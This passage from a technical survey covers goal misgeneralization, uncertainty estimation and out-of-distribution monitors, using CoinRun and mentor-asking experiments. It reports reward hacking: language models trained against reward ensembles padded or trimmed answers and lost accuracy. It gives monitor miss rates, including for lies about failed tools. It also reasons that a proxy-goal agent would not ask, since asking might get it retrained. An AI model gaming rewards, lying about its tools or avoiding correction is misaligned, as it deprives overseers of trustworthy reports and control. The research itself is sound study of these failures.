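- An ensemble of five from separate pretraining runs won 90%.

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models to earn high scores from the ensembles. An assistant began formatting about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. According to the team, training pushed the responses far from the reward models' own data, where all the members made the same error.

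Later studies found the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the judgments of several evaluators kept gaining reward while its accuracy on math problems fell, as it had with one evaluator. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the harm from independent, unbiased errors in *n* reward models shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but that shared errors remain. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) finds that disagreement among judges gives no information about an error they all make. Agreement among similarly trained networks is therefore only weak evidence that a goal is unambiguous, although disagreement is good evidence that it is ambiguous.

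### Stated confidence and agreement in meaning

Training several large language models is expensive, so most methods for estimating their uncertainty use a single model. The simplest is stated confidence, in which the user asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Evidence on its calibration is mixed. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training on human preferences could make them overconfident.

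Testing a stated probability is difficult because most events happen only once. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating peer review, loan defaults and secret leaks by an AI worker. Each written case leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome, and the correct probability can be calculated exactly, such as a 0.86 chance that a journal will accept a paper. Of 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct probabilities in peer review and Sonnet 5.5 in the other two domains. Dai and colleagues also point out that a model could be perfectly calibrated by giving the overall average for every case. An agent could not use that kind of confidence to decide when to ask.

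Semantic entropy, which dates from 2023, measures whether a model's answers agree in meaning. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning, using another model to check whether each answer implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

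For example, if a model names the capital of Australia ten times, and seven answers mean "Canberra" and three mean "Sydney", the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, however the model words them. If all ten mean "Sydney", the entropy is zero, even though the answer is wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a similar case in which a model gave the same wrong answer five times. Estimates can also be too low for statistical reasons: *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that common approximations underestimate semantic entropy.

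The conference paper *Position* argues that most current methods for estimating uncertainty in language models are just a form of clustering, which measures whether answers are consistent rather than whether they are correct. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes adding a measure of disagreement between language models of similar size. This can expose an error that only one model makes, but models with similar training may share it.

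### Confidence over a whole run

An agent that takes many steps needs to know whether the whole task is going well, and accurate confidence in each step does not provide this. Lin and colleagues prove it with a task of two steps, both of which must succeed. Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. Each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 per step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time, because both steps succeed on heads. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is still 0.25 and the task never succeeds. In general, if the steps succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

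P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

An agent that has learned a proxy goal can also estimate its chances at each step accurately and still fail at the intended goal. For example, a CoinRun agent could be right to be 99% confident of clearing each obstacle on a run that is certain to miss the coin.

Lin and colleagues also asked language-model agents, at every step, how likely they were to complete the whole task, and compared the answers with a baseline that used only the step number. The agents looked up answers to questions in at most six steps (HotpotQA) and did simulated household chores in at most 50 (ALFWorld). In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a step from a successful run receives a higher estimate than one from a failed run, and guessing would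 score 0.5.

| Task and model | Calibration error: stated confidence | Calibration error: step number | Ranking: stated confidence | Ranking: step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number works well in ALFWorld because successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going at step 40 is probably failing. Llama's stated confidence was worse than guessing. The differences on HotpotQA were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, its stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number, but the model was overconfident at every step (calibration error 0.248). Stated confidence therefore did not consistently beat the baseline. Most of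 these models are small, and the only frontier model attempted only the short task, so the results may not hold for the strongest agents on long tasks.

In ALFWorld, Qwen underestimated its chance of success by 12 percentage points over the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 points over the last ten. Among runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that point, both models' confidence in the action averaged about 0.85, yet at most about one in ten of these runs succeeded. An agent that asked only when its stated confidence was low would usually have missed the best time to ask.

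Newer methods estimate the outcome of a run directly. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases its confidence estimate on the whole run instead of only the final action. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent when the probabilities it states at each step match the eventual result. In several environments, this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of the outcome. Both methods need examples of success and failure, so they would not help a CoinRun agent whose examples all had the coin at the wall.

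## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

A network may be confident, and every member of an ensemble may agree, even in a situation unlike any in training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors aim to catch such situations by scoring how unusual an input is and raising an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The agent could then ask, defer or take a fallback action.

### Three kinds of score

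The cheapest scores use the network's output. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum-probability score treats an input as unfamiliar if the highest of these probabilities is low. The energy score uses the logits directly:

E(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*))

Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is the logit for class *k*, and higher energy suggests a less familiar input. The two scores can disagree because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If the logits for two actions are 10 and 2 in one situation and 2 and −6 in another, the preferred action has probability 0.9997 in both, but the energy rises from about −10 to −2.

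Other scores use the network's features, meaning its internal activations, usually from the last layer before the output. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's features *z* with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features:

D² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

A deviation increases D² more in directions where the training data varied little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A shift of 5 adds 25 to D² along the first feature but only 0.25 along the second.

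A one-class model is a network whose only job is detection. The best-known example is Deep SVDD ("support vector data description"), which researchers have also tried as a trigger for asking in CoinRun. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs and then reconstructs them, on ordinary inputs. Fix a center *c* at the average of their compressed forms.
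2. Discard the part that reconstructs. Train the remaining part, φ, to minimize the average of ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖² over the training inputs, plus a penalty on large weights.
3. Score each new input by its squared distance from *c*, and flag it if it falls outside a sphere of a chosen radius.

A network could minimize these distances by sending every input to *c*, but then nothing would look unfamiliar. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that, to prevent this, the network must not have bias terms, which are constants that would let it output *c* whatever the input. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows that training inputs may also leave much of the sphere empty, so an abnormal input could land inside it.

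### Setting the threshold

Designers rarely have examples of the situations they want to detect, so they usually set the threshold from familiar data. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) used the 99th percentile of the training scores, so 1% of training inputs exceed the threshold. New inputs of the same kind may exceed it more often, because the network was fitted to the training inputs. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) therefore uses a second dataset to set the threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms.

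A 1% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that runs the test at every time step. On a familiar level lasting 500 steps, the test would produce five false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. In practice, consecutive images are similar, so the alarms would cluster and more levels would have none. If the alarms were independent, limiting them to 1% of levels would require a threshold near the 99.998th percentile, which designers could estimate only from well over 50,000 familiar steps.

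The percentile controls only the rate of false alarms. The number of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses depends on what those inputs are. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a difficult image benchmark, the best detector for ordinary classifiers accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

### Novelty and goal ambiguity

In CoinRun, a score that measures how much of the image has changed would be higher for a new background than for a coin moved behind the agent, although only the moved coin reverses the direction the agent should go. Even a perfect novelty detector would not flag the training levels, where the goal is ambiguous but nothing is unfamiliar.

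In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found both false positives and false negatives. They trained a guard model to classify a language model's conversations as safe or unsafe, using data that excluded seven kinds of misbehavior. They then combined it with out-of-distribution (OOD) scores and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

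| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught (average of eight test sets, seven of them new kinds) | Lies about missing or failed tools caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 2.7% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity | 45.7% | 0.7% | 97.8% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It worked poorly on lies about tools because only a few words were out of place, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted their effect on the score. Like the moved coin, those words were a small change that greatly altered the right response.

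False alarms are easier to fix than missed changes, because designers get no alert about a missed change. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the Mahalanobis distance, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as much misbehavior as before. Designers could likewise add harmless examples of a new CoinRun background.

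*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, rather than how many unfamiliar inputs. This is closer to what an agent needs, but testing a monitor this way requires situations in which the designers know that the agent's action is wrong. CoinRun's training levels never separate the coin from the wall, so they can't be used to test whether a monitor catches an agent that heads for the wall instead of the coin.

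A network's features may also lose the information a detector needs. Yang and colleagues model training as compression that minimizes I(*x*; *z*) − β I(*z*; *y*), where *x* is the input, *z* the features, *y* the label, I mutual information and β a weight. Suppose a property is constant throughout training and independent of the features that determine the label. Keeping it would make *z* more complex without improving predictions, so the ideal *z* contains no information about it. Real networks compress less completely, but models trained only on medical images still had a false-positive rate of 53% (at a 95% true-positive rate) when the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits.

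By similar reasoning, an agent trained with the coin always at the wall gains little from representing the distance between the two. Features from a network pretrained on varied images preserve more information. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the error rate with these features was 0.9% on images from other domains but 79.7% on unfamiliar classes within the training domain. Such features might help detect a new background but not a moved coin.

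### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because neither feature-based nor output-based scores measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether the input produces unusual features, and output-based scores measure whether the network's output is uncertain among the known labels.

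In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores based on a model's outputs also failed often. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

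Li, Lu and colleagues also trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that had seen the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Its errors show how much information the features lack. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard test, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because most features are irrelevant to any particular change. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis distance detector by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so designers would have to know in advance what was going to change.

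Ensembles don't avoid this problem. Their members' disagreement about labels shrinks as familiar data accumulates, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.

Balachandran (2026) responds in *Decodable but Not Detectable* that a faulty benchmark can also make a detector look bad. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 at identifying memos as unfamiliar, which is worse than guessing, because its training data contained memos. With the memos removed from that data, it reached 0.911. This corrects one kind of test but does not refute the main argument, and Balachandran considers the two findings complementary. In 19 correctly constructed tests, a classifier with access to labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels did as well.

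An agent with an ambiguous goal needs to know more than whether an input comes from a different distribution than its training data, which is the question Li, Lu and colleagues want detectors to address. A new background and a moved coin would both mean the input comes from a different distribution, but the agent needs to know which difference changes what its designers want it to do.

### When detection can be learned

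In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable for a collection of paired familiar and unfamiliar distributions if, as the data grows, one algorithm's error approaches the lowest its set of classifiers allows on every pair. No algorithm can do this if the collection includes every possible pair, because some of them overlap. In CoinRun, for example, a randomly placed coin can land beside the wall and produce a level that could have come from training.

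Some of their impossibility results hold even without overlap. But they also prove that detection is learnable under certain conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both meaning and style. They conclude that no detector will work everywhere. Consistent with this, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 image models and found that the particular pairing of model and detector accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance.

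Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of the impossibility results. Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, an algorithm may be unable to learn to tell them apart, including when it can use as many examples as each case requires, with no limit fixed in advance. However many examples it is given, unfamiliar inputs could still lie in the gaps between them.

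A detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs if they are guaranteed to be some distance from familiar ones. If every unfamiliar input is more than τ away from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as it gets more examples. Like the enumeration algorithm in KWIK, it accepts an input only if every possibility consistent with the examples allows it. For the moved coin, however, τ measured in pixels would have to be tiny, and the detector would need enough training levels that every familiar level is within τ of one of them.

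### Classifiers that can answer "none of these"

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, so one trained on cats and dogs would label even random noise as a cat or a dog. In open-category classification, the classifier can also answer "none of the known classes". Some alignment writers hoped this would help agents recognize when to ask. *Ambiguity Detection*, an online proposal, suggests that solving this problem could lead to agents that "robustly know when to ask for clarification".

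One proposal penalizes a classifier during training for the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to known classes. A classifier trained on cats would then label only inputs similar to its examples as cats, and everything else as unknown. A second penalty, on complexity, keeps the classifier from recognizing only the exact training images.

In the tank fable, such a classifier might well label a tank in sunshine "unknown" even if it had no concept of weather, and this would be a good time to ask. But it might also label a tank in snow or from a new angle "unknown", and could end up asking too many questions, like Soares's hypothetical system that asked about wind patterns. The penalty is also hard to compute because there are far too many possible images to check. The proposal left experiments to future work.

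A simpler approach is to add an "other" class and train the network on examples of it. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network classified bottles and cans as "other" but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The extra class therefore helps mainly with inputs that resemble those the designers anticipated.

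### Detection in agents that act

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, and some faults become visible only over several steps. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced faults a third of the way through runs of up to 500 steps. The table gives results for the detector with the highest AUROC on each fault. A delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

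| Fault | AUROC | Average steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Some sensor readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Engine control intermittently stuck | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movement amplified | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Sensor readings delayed | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movement amplified only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Some of the delays are due to how the alarm threshold was set. The best detector for the amplified-movement fault predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its threshold was the highest score it gave to any held-out normal step, so it seldom raised an alarm. Another detector, which used a percentile threshold, had a slightly lower AUROC on this fault (0.899) and raised an alarm after 27 steps on average.

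With delayed readings, as with the moved coin, every part is familiar and only the combination is wrong. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the steps with delayed readings, the best detector also flagged 84.6% of normal steps. Shuffled readings also consist of ordinary values, but a detector that tracked how readings changed over time found them almost perfectly. So detectors can recognize unfamiliar combinations if their scores capture the relevant relationship, such as the distance between the coin and the wall.

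*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) estimates a robot's progress on a task from its neural network and treats stalled progress as evidence of an unfamiliar state. The method scored 0.910 on tasks used to train the detector and 0.851 on new ones. It may be less useful against goal misgeneralization, because a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin keeps making progress toward the wall.

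## Experiments on whether a trained agent notices that its goal no longer fits

An agent that has already learned a proxy goal is a harder test for uncertainty estimates and novelty detectors. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report what they believe is the first study of asking for help in this situation. They trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin and let the agent ask a mentor for help.

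### Asking for help in CoinRun

The mentor was a second network, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Both networks learned through PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At each time step, a rule determined whether the agent asked the mentor for help. If the agent asked, the mentor's action replaced the agent's own for that step only. The agent could not ask which goal the designers intended, and it learned nothing from the mentor's actions.

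The team ran each rule on 1,000 levels. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and every other outcome earned nothing. The team didn't deduct points for asking, because the value of a mentor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, it plotted average reward against the ask rate, the share of time steps on which the agent asked. One rule is better than another if it earns more reward at the same ask rate.

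Five of the rules relied on the agent's output. The agent asked when its highest action probability was low, when the probability of its chosen action was low, when the logit for either action was low, or when entropy was high. The thresholds were percentiles of the values recorded on the training levels. When the threshold was the 20th percentile of the highest action probability, the agent asked about 20% of the time, and ask rates matched other percentiles just as closely. Moving the coin had apparently done little to change how often the agent was unsure.

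The agent earned more with each of the five rules than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and the rules worked about equally well. But it rarely asked when it came across the coin. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, by which time it had usually made its mistake.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent had little experience of what to do at the wall, because training levels ended when it reached the coin there. It may have been unsure only about how to move, not about its goal. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained were also feedforward networks, which keep no memory of earlier images, so such an agent could not detect that a level had gone on too long.

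The team then tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the center of the training data. One version used the raw image and barely beat the rules based on the agent's output, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. The other used features from the agent's second-to-last layer and did clearly better. It asked for help throughout the level, but the team found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

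### The random-asking baseline

The most important comparison was with an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every time step. Random asking did significantly better than the five output-based rules and about as well as Deep SVDD.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that the reason is timing, because random requests also fall in the early and middle parts of a level. Suppose an agent spends 20 time steps near the coin and asks for help with 10% probability at each step. The chance that it asks at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no help near the coin. One request may not be enough, since the agent returns to its own policy on the next step, but it gives the mentor some chance to steer the agent toward the coin.

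The earlier improvement over the agent's score alone does not show that the agent noticed anything, because handing control to a better player tends to raise the score whenever it happens. To show that, a warning sign has to beat random asking at the same ask rate, and none of the seven rules clearly did.

### Do the agent's features represent the coin?

Random asking did well, but better timing could have improved results much further. The team showed this by training two "skyline" policies, which chose at each step between the agent's action and the mentor's. One received the raw image and the other the agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone. They learned on the test levels, so they show what is achievable but are not a practical method.

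| Input to the skyline policy | Ask rate (by time step) with the coin present | Ask rate with no coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the raw image consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The one that received the agent's features tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to choose between walking on and jumping. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so it could often get help at the right moment without recognizing a coin.

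Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The network did not have to track the coin in training, because running right was enough to earn the reward. Yang and colleagues predict the same kind of loss of information from their compression argument. If the inference is correct, no rule based on the agent's features or action probabilities can detect that the coin has moved, at any threshold.

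This evidence is indirect. Asking at ledges worked so well that the second skyline policy would have gained little from learning to detect a faint trace of the coin in the features. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is visible. Other results suggest that similar agents respond to the coin at least a little. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the visible one less often than that. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got the coin slightly more often than a baseline that just moved right. The features may contain a trace of the coin that is too weak for these detectors to use.

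### Disagreement between the actor and the critic

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. In CoinRun the two learned different proxy goals, so disagreement between them might serve as a warning sign.

When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. A designer could therefore have the agent ask whenever it keeps moving away from positions that its critic rates highly.

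That rule would have raised an alarm at the wall but not at the coin, which made no significant difference to the critic's estimates at any stage of a level. Disagreement between the two parts showed that at least one had the wrong goal, and in fact neither had learned the intended one.

Langosco and colleagues also point out that an actor could pursue a proxy goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. The rule would then be much more useful, because the critic's estimate would fall as the agent left the coin behind. But nobody has shown that critics tend to generalize better than actors, and in CoinRun the critic did not.

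### Following a bad partner despite low reward

An agent can also fail to notice a problem even when the evidence is part of its input. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a simulated 3D world in the correct order, which changes each episode. The agent earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it observes its past reward.

In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared. The researchers then gave it a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following and received repeated penalties. It would usually have scored 0 or 1 by standing still or moving randomly, so its skill at following made the result much worse.

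Ideally, the agent would have followed the new partner to the second sphere, observed the penalty and started exploring by itself. Shah and colleagues write that the agent could, in principle, easily realize its mistake from the rewards it observes. But every partner in training knew the correct order, so training never rewarded the agent for leaving a partner after a penalty.

Richer features alone would not help such an agent, because it also needs to learn what a run of penalties implies about its goal. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. This could teach it to be selective about whom it follows, but designers would have to foresee that partners may be unreliable.

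### A benchmark of 19 environments

Results from one game can't show whether random asking is generally hard to beat. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, evaluating more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask. The environments are three grid-navigation tasks, 11 video games and five simulated robot tasks. The problem is called "Learning to Yield and Request Control", and the benchmark is called YRC-Bench. The journal paper, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), uses the name YRC-0 for the version of the problem in which the agent has no contact with the mentor during training.

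Unlike the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin, the benchmark reduces the agent's reward when it gets help. Each step under the mentor's control subtracts α × R̄, where R̄ is the mentor's average reward per step and α is a number from 0 to 1 that the user chooses. For example, if the mentor earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, then R̄ is 0.1 and each step under the mentor's control subtracts 0.05 points. Getting help at every step would use up half the reward. Danesh and colleagues tested each method at several values of α and combined the results into one score.

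The choice of threshold is difficult because the designers have neither the new tasks nor the mentor when they make it. Danesh and colleagues address this with simulated validation, which imitates the test using only what is available during training:

| Part of the test | Real test | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New tasks | Training tasks |
| Mentor | A policy that does well on the new tasks | The agent, which has mastered the training tasks |
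| Agent that needs help | The agent | A weakened version of the agent |

The weakened copy had half as much training for the games and grid tasks, and learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot tasks. The designers try each candidate threshold in the simulated test and keep the one that scores best. They need a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks to weaken the copy by a suitable amount. The team left out environments where they could not produce a good enough match, so the method's results may look better than they would on an arbitrary task.

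In most environments, a perfect validator, which measured performance on the real test, would have chosen only slightly better policies. CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. The simulation is also limited as a model of ambiguous goals, because the weakened agent fails from lack of skill, whereas an agent with a proxy goal may be fully skilled. In the original CoinRun problem, every simulated level would have the coin at the wall, so the simulation could not reward asking when the coin is somewhere else.

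### What the benchmark found

No method had the highest score in more than three environments, partly because several used the same detector with different inputs and could split the wins. But random asking, with its probability chosen by simulated validation, again did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in multiple environments.

The other methods ranked differently than in the moved-coin experiment. Rules based on the agent's output significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues suggest that such simple rules are often enough when a change affects the agent's behavior more than the appearance of its surroundings. They used Deep SVDD with its default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

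Some methods came close to the best achievable score. In one grid task, where the agent has to cross a gap in a field of lava and one wrong move is fatal, the agent's action probabilities separated safe moves from dangerous ones fairly well. The robot tasks were much harder. When the robot had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best practical method scored 0.73, while even the weakest policy trained directly on the test tasks scored 0.83. The gap was larger in the other four robot tasks.

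These directly trained policies resemble the skyline policies in CoinRun. They performed substantially better than the practical methods in 10 environments, and Danesh and colleagues conclude that a single threshold on a confidence score is too simple a rule. However, the comparison does not isolate that cause, because the better policies were more complex and had also practiced with the mentor on the new tasks.

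In 15 of the 19 environments, directly trained policies that received raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid tasks, whose observations are already compact. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone does not learn helpful, easily extracted information about uncertainty.

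This supports the diagnosis in CoinRun, but most of it concerns the agent's skill. The benchmark's CoinRun test moves from easy levels to hard ones and keeps the coin next to the wall. Other tests use larger mazes or unfamiliar objects. A policy that asks at the right times in these environments may only have learned where the agent is likely to fail while pursuing the correct goal.

### Imperfect mentors

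The mentors in both studies were programs that answered instantly every time the agent asked. An agent that asks for help on 10% of time steps would interrupt its mentor 50 times in a 500-step level, which few people would tolerate. Trinh and colleagues propose that future agents hand over control for longer periods and learn from the help they receive. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated mentors may not capture human variability and biases, and that the burden of real help varies with the circumstances.

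Mentors can also be wrong. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) studied agents that could consult an existing controller while learning continuous control tasks. They made the controllers worse in three ways: poor tuning, biased actions and noisy observations. No method was best in every case. When the controller was about as good as what an agent could learn alone, one method did worse than learning with no controller. The study shows that results with a near-ideal mentor may not carry over to a flawed one. It doesn't show how an agent with the wrong goal would respond to bad advice, because its agents used help to learn a task whose reward they could observe.

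### Finding the problem from outside the agent

Other recent work relies on people or the training process, rather than the agent, to detect the problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests that a person can read. In one case study, an agent had to reach a goal square while avoiding lava, and both stayed in the same places throughout training. The tree showed that the agent had learned a solution to that one layout, not the general goal. This check requires no new levels and no signal from the agent, but a person can only read a tree if it is small, and a network that plays CoinRun from images is far more complex.

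Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to expose the problem during training by selecting levels according to regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that pursues a proxy goal has high regret on levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so training can concentrate on those levels even if they are rare. In grid worlds, agents trained this way were more robust to goal misgeneralization than agents trained on randomly sampled levels, although the method did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The method requires a reward function that can score the agent on such levels, which an agent usually lacks once it is in use.

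Most of the agents in these experiments were small and learned a single game or simulated task from scratch. The CoinRun agents had no general knowledge from which to work out what a designer might have meant by a coin. Language models have much more of that knowledge but can still fail to notice missing information. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that leading coding agents scored 75–89% with full information and only 4–24% when they had to detect the ambiguity themselves.

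## Whether a system can know that its own learned goal is ambiguous

A current language model could probably explain the ambiguity in CoinRun from a description of the training levels. It is harder for a system to detect the same ambiguity in a goal that it has learned itself. A system that does this and then asks has to meet four conditions:

1. It represents the feature that separates the goals, such as the position of the coin.
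2. It represents that its training fits both goals.
3. It can tell which goal drives its own behavior.
4. It is disposed to act on this information, for example by asking.

### How each condition can fail

A system cannot ask whether its goal involves coins if none of its features represent coins. Even if it had an accurate record of how narrow its training was and asked about every gap it found, it would find no gap involving coins. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues tested seems to have had this problem, since its features apparently did not represent the coin.

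A network can represent coins and walls without representing that they always appeared together in training. Training changes its weights but doesn't give it a record of the levels it played. The network could therefore recognize a coin in the middle of a level without having any information that this arrangement is new, or that its past rewards were consistent with either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the wall.

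An agent may also be wrong about which goal it has learned. Suppose it reads a description of its training, works out that two goals fit, and asks which one the designers want. They answer "the coin". If the agent wrongly believes it is already pursuing coins, it will keep following a policy that takes it past the next coin.

An agent with a settled proxy goal may have an accurate model of what people meant and still have no reason to use it. To an agent that pursues the right-hand wall, the designers' wish for coins is only a fact about the world, like the position of an enemy. Asking them what they want would not help it reach the wall and might lead them to retrain it. An agent whose goal is to satisfy people's wishes does have a reason to ask, at least until it has learned enough about those wishes.

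### What feedback on behavior cannot guarantee

The main proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* centers on an agent that understands its world but pursues the wrong goal. The proof starts from an environment, a set *S* of training distributions (the kinds of situation available for training), the training objective *U* and another goal *Ũ*. The environment is ambiguous between the goals if, for every distribution in *S*, exactly the same policies are optimal for *U* and for *Ũ*. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy optimal for *Ũ* does very badly on *U*. CoinRun's training levels are ambiguous in this sense between "get the coin" and "reach the wall", and the goals diverge when the coin is moved.

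The general result about goals takes four steps:

1. Consider an agent that has a correct model of its environment and acts optimally for *Ũ* under every distribution.
2. Under every training distribution, its policy is also optimal for *U*, because the sets of optimal policies are the same.
3. A training method that may output any agent with optimal behavior in training may therefore output this one.
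4. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent does very badly on *U*.

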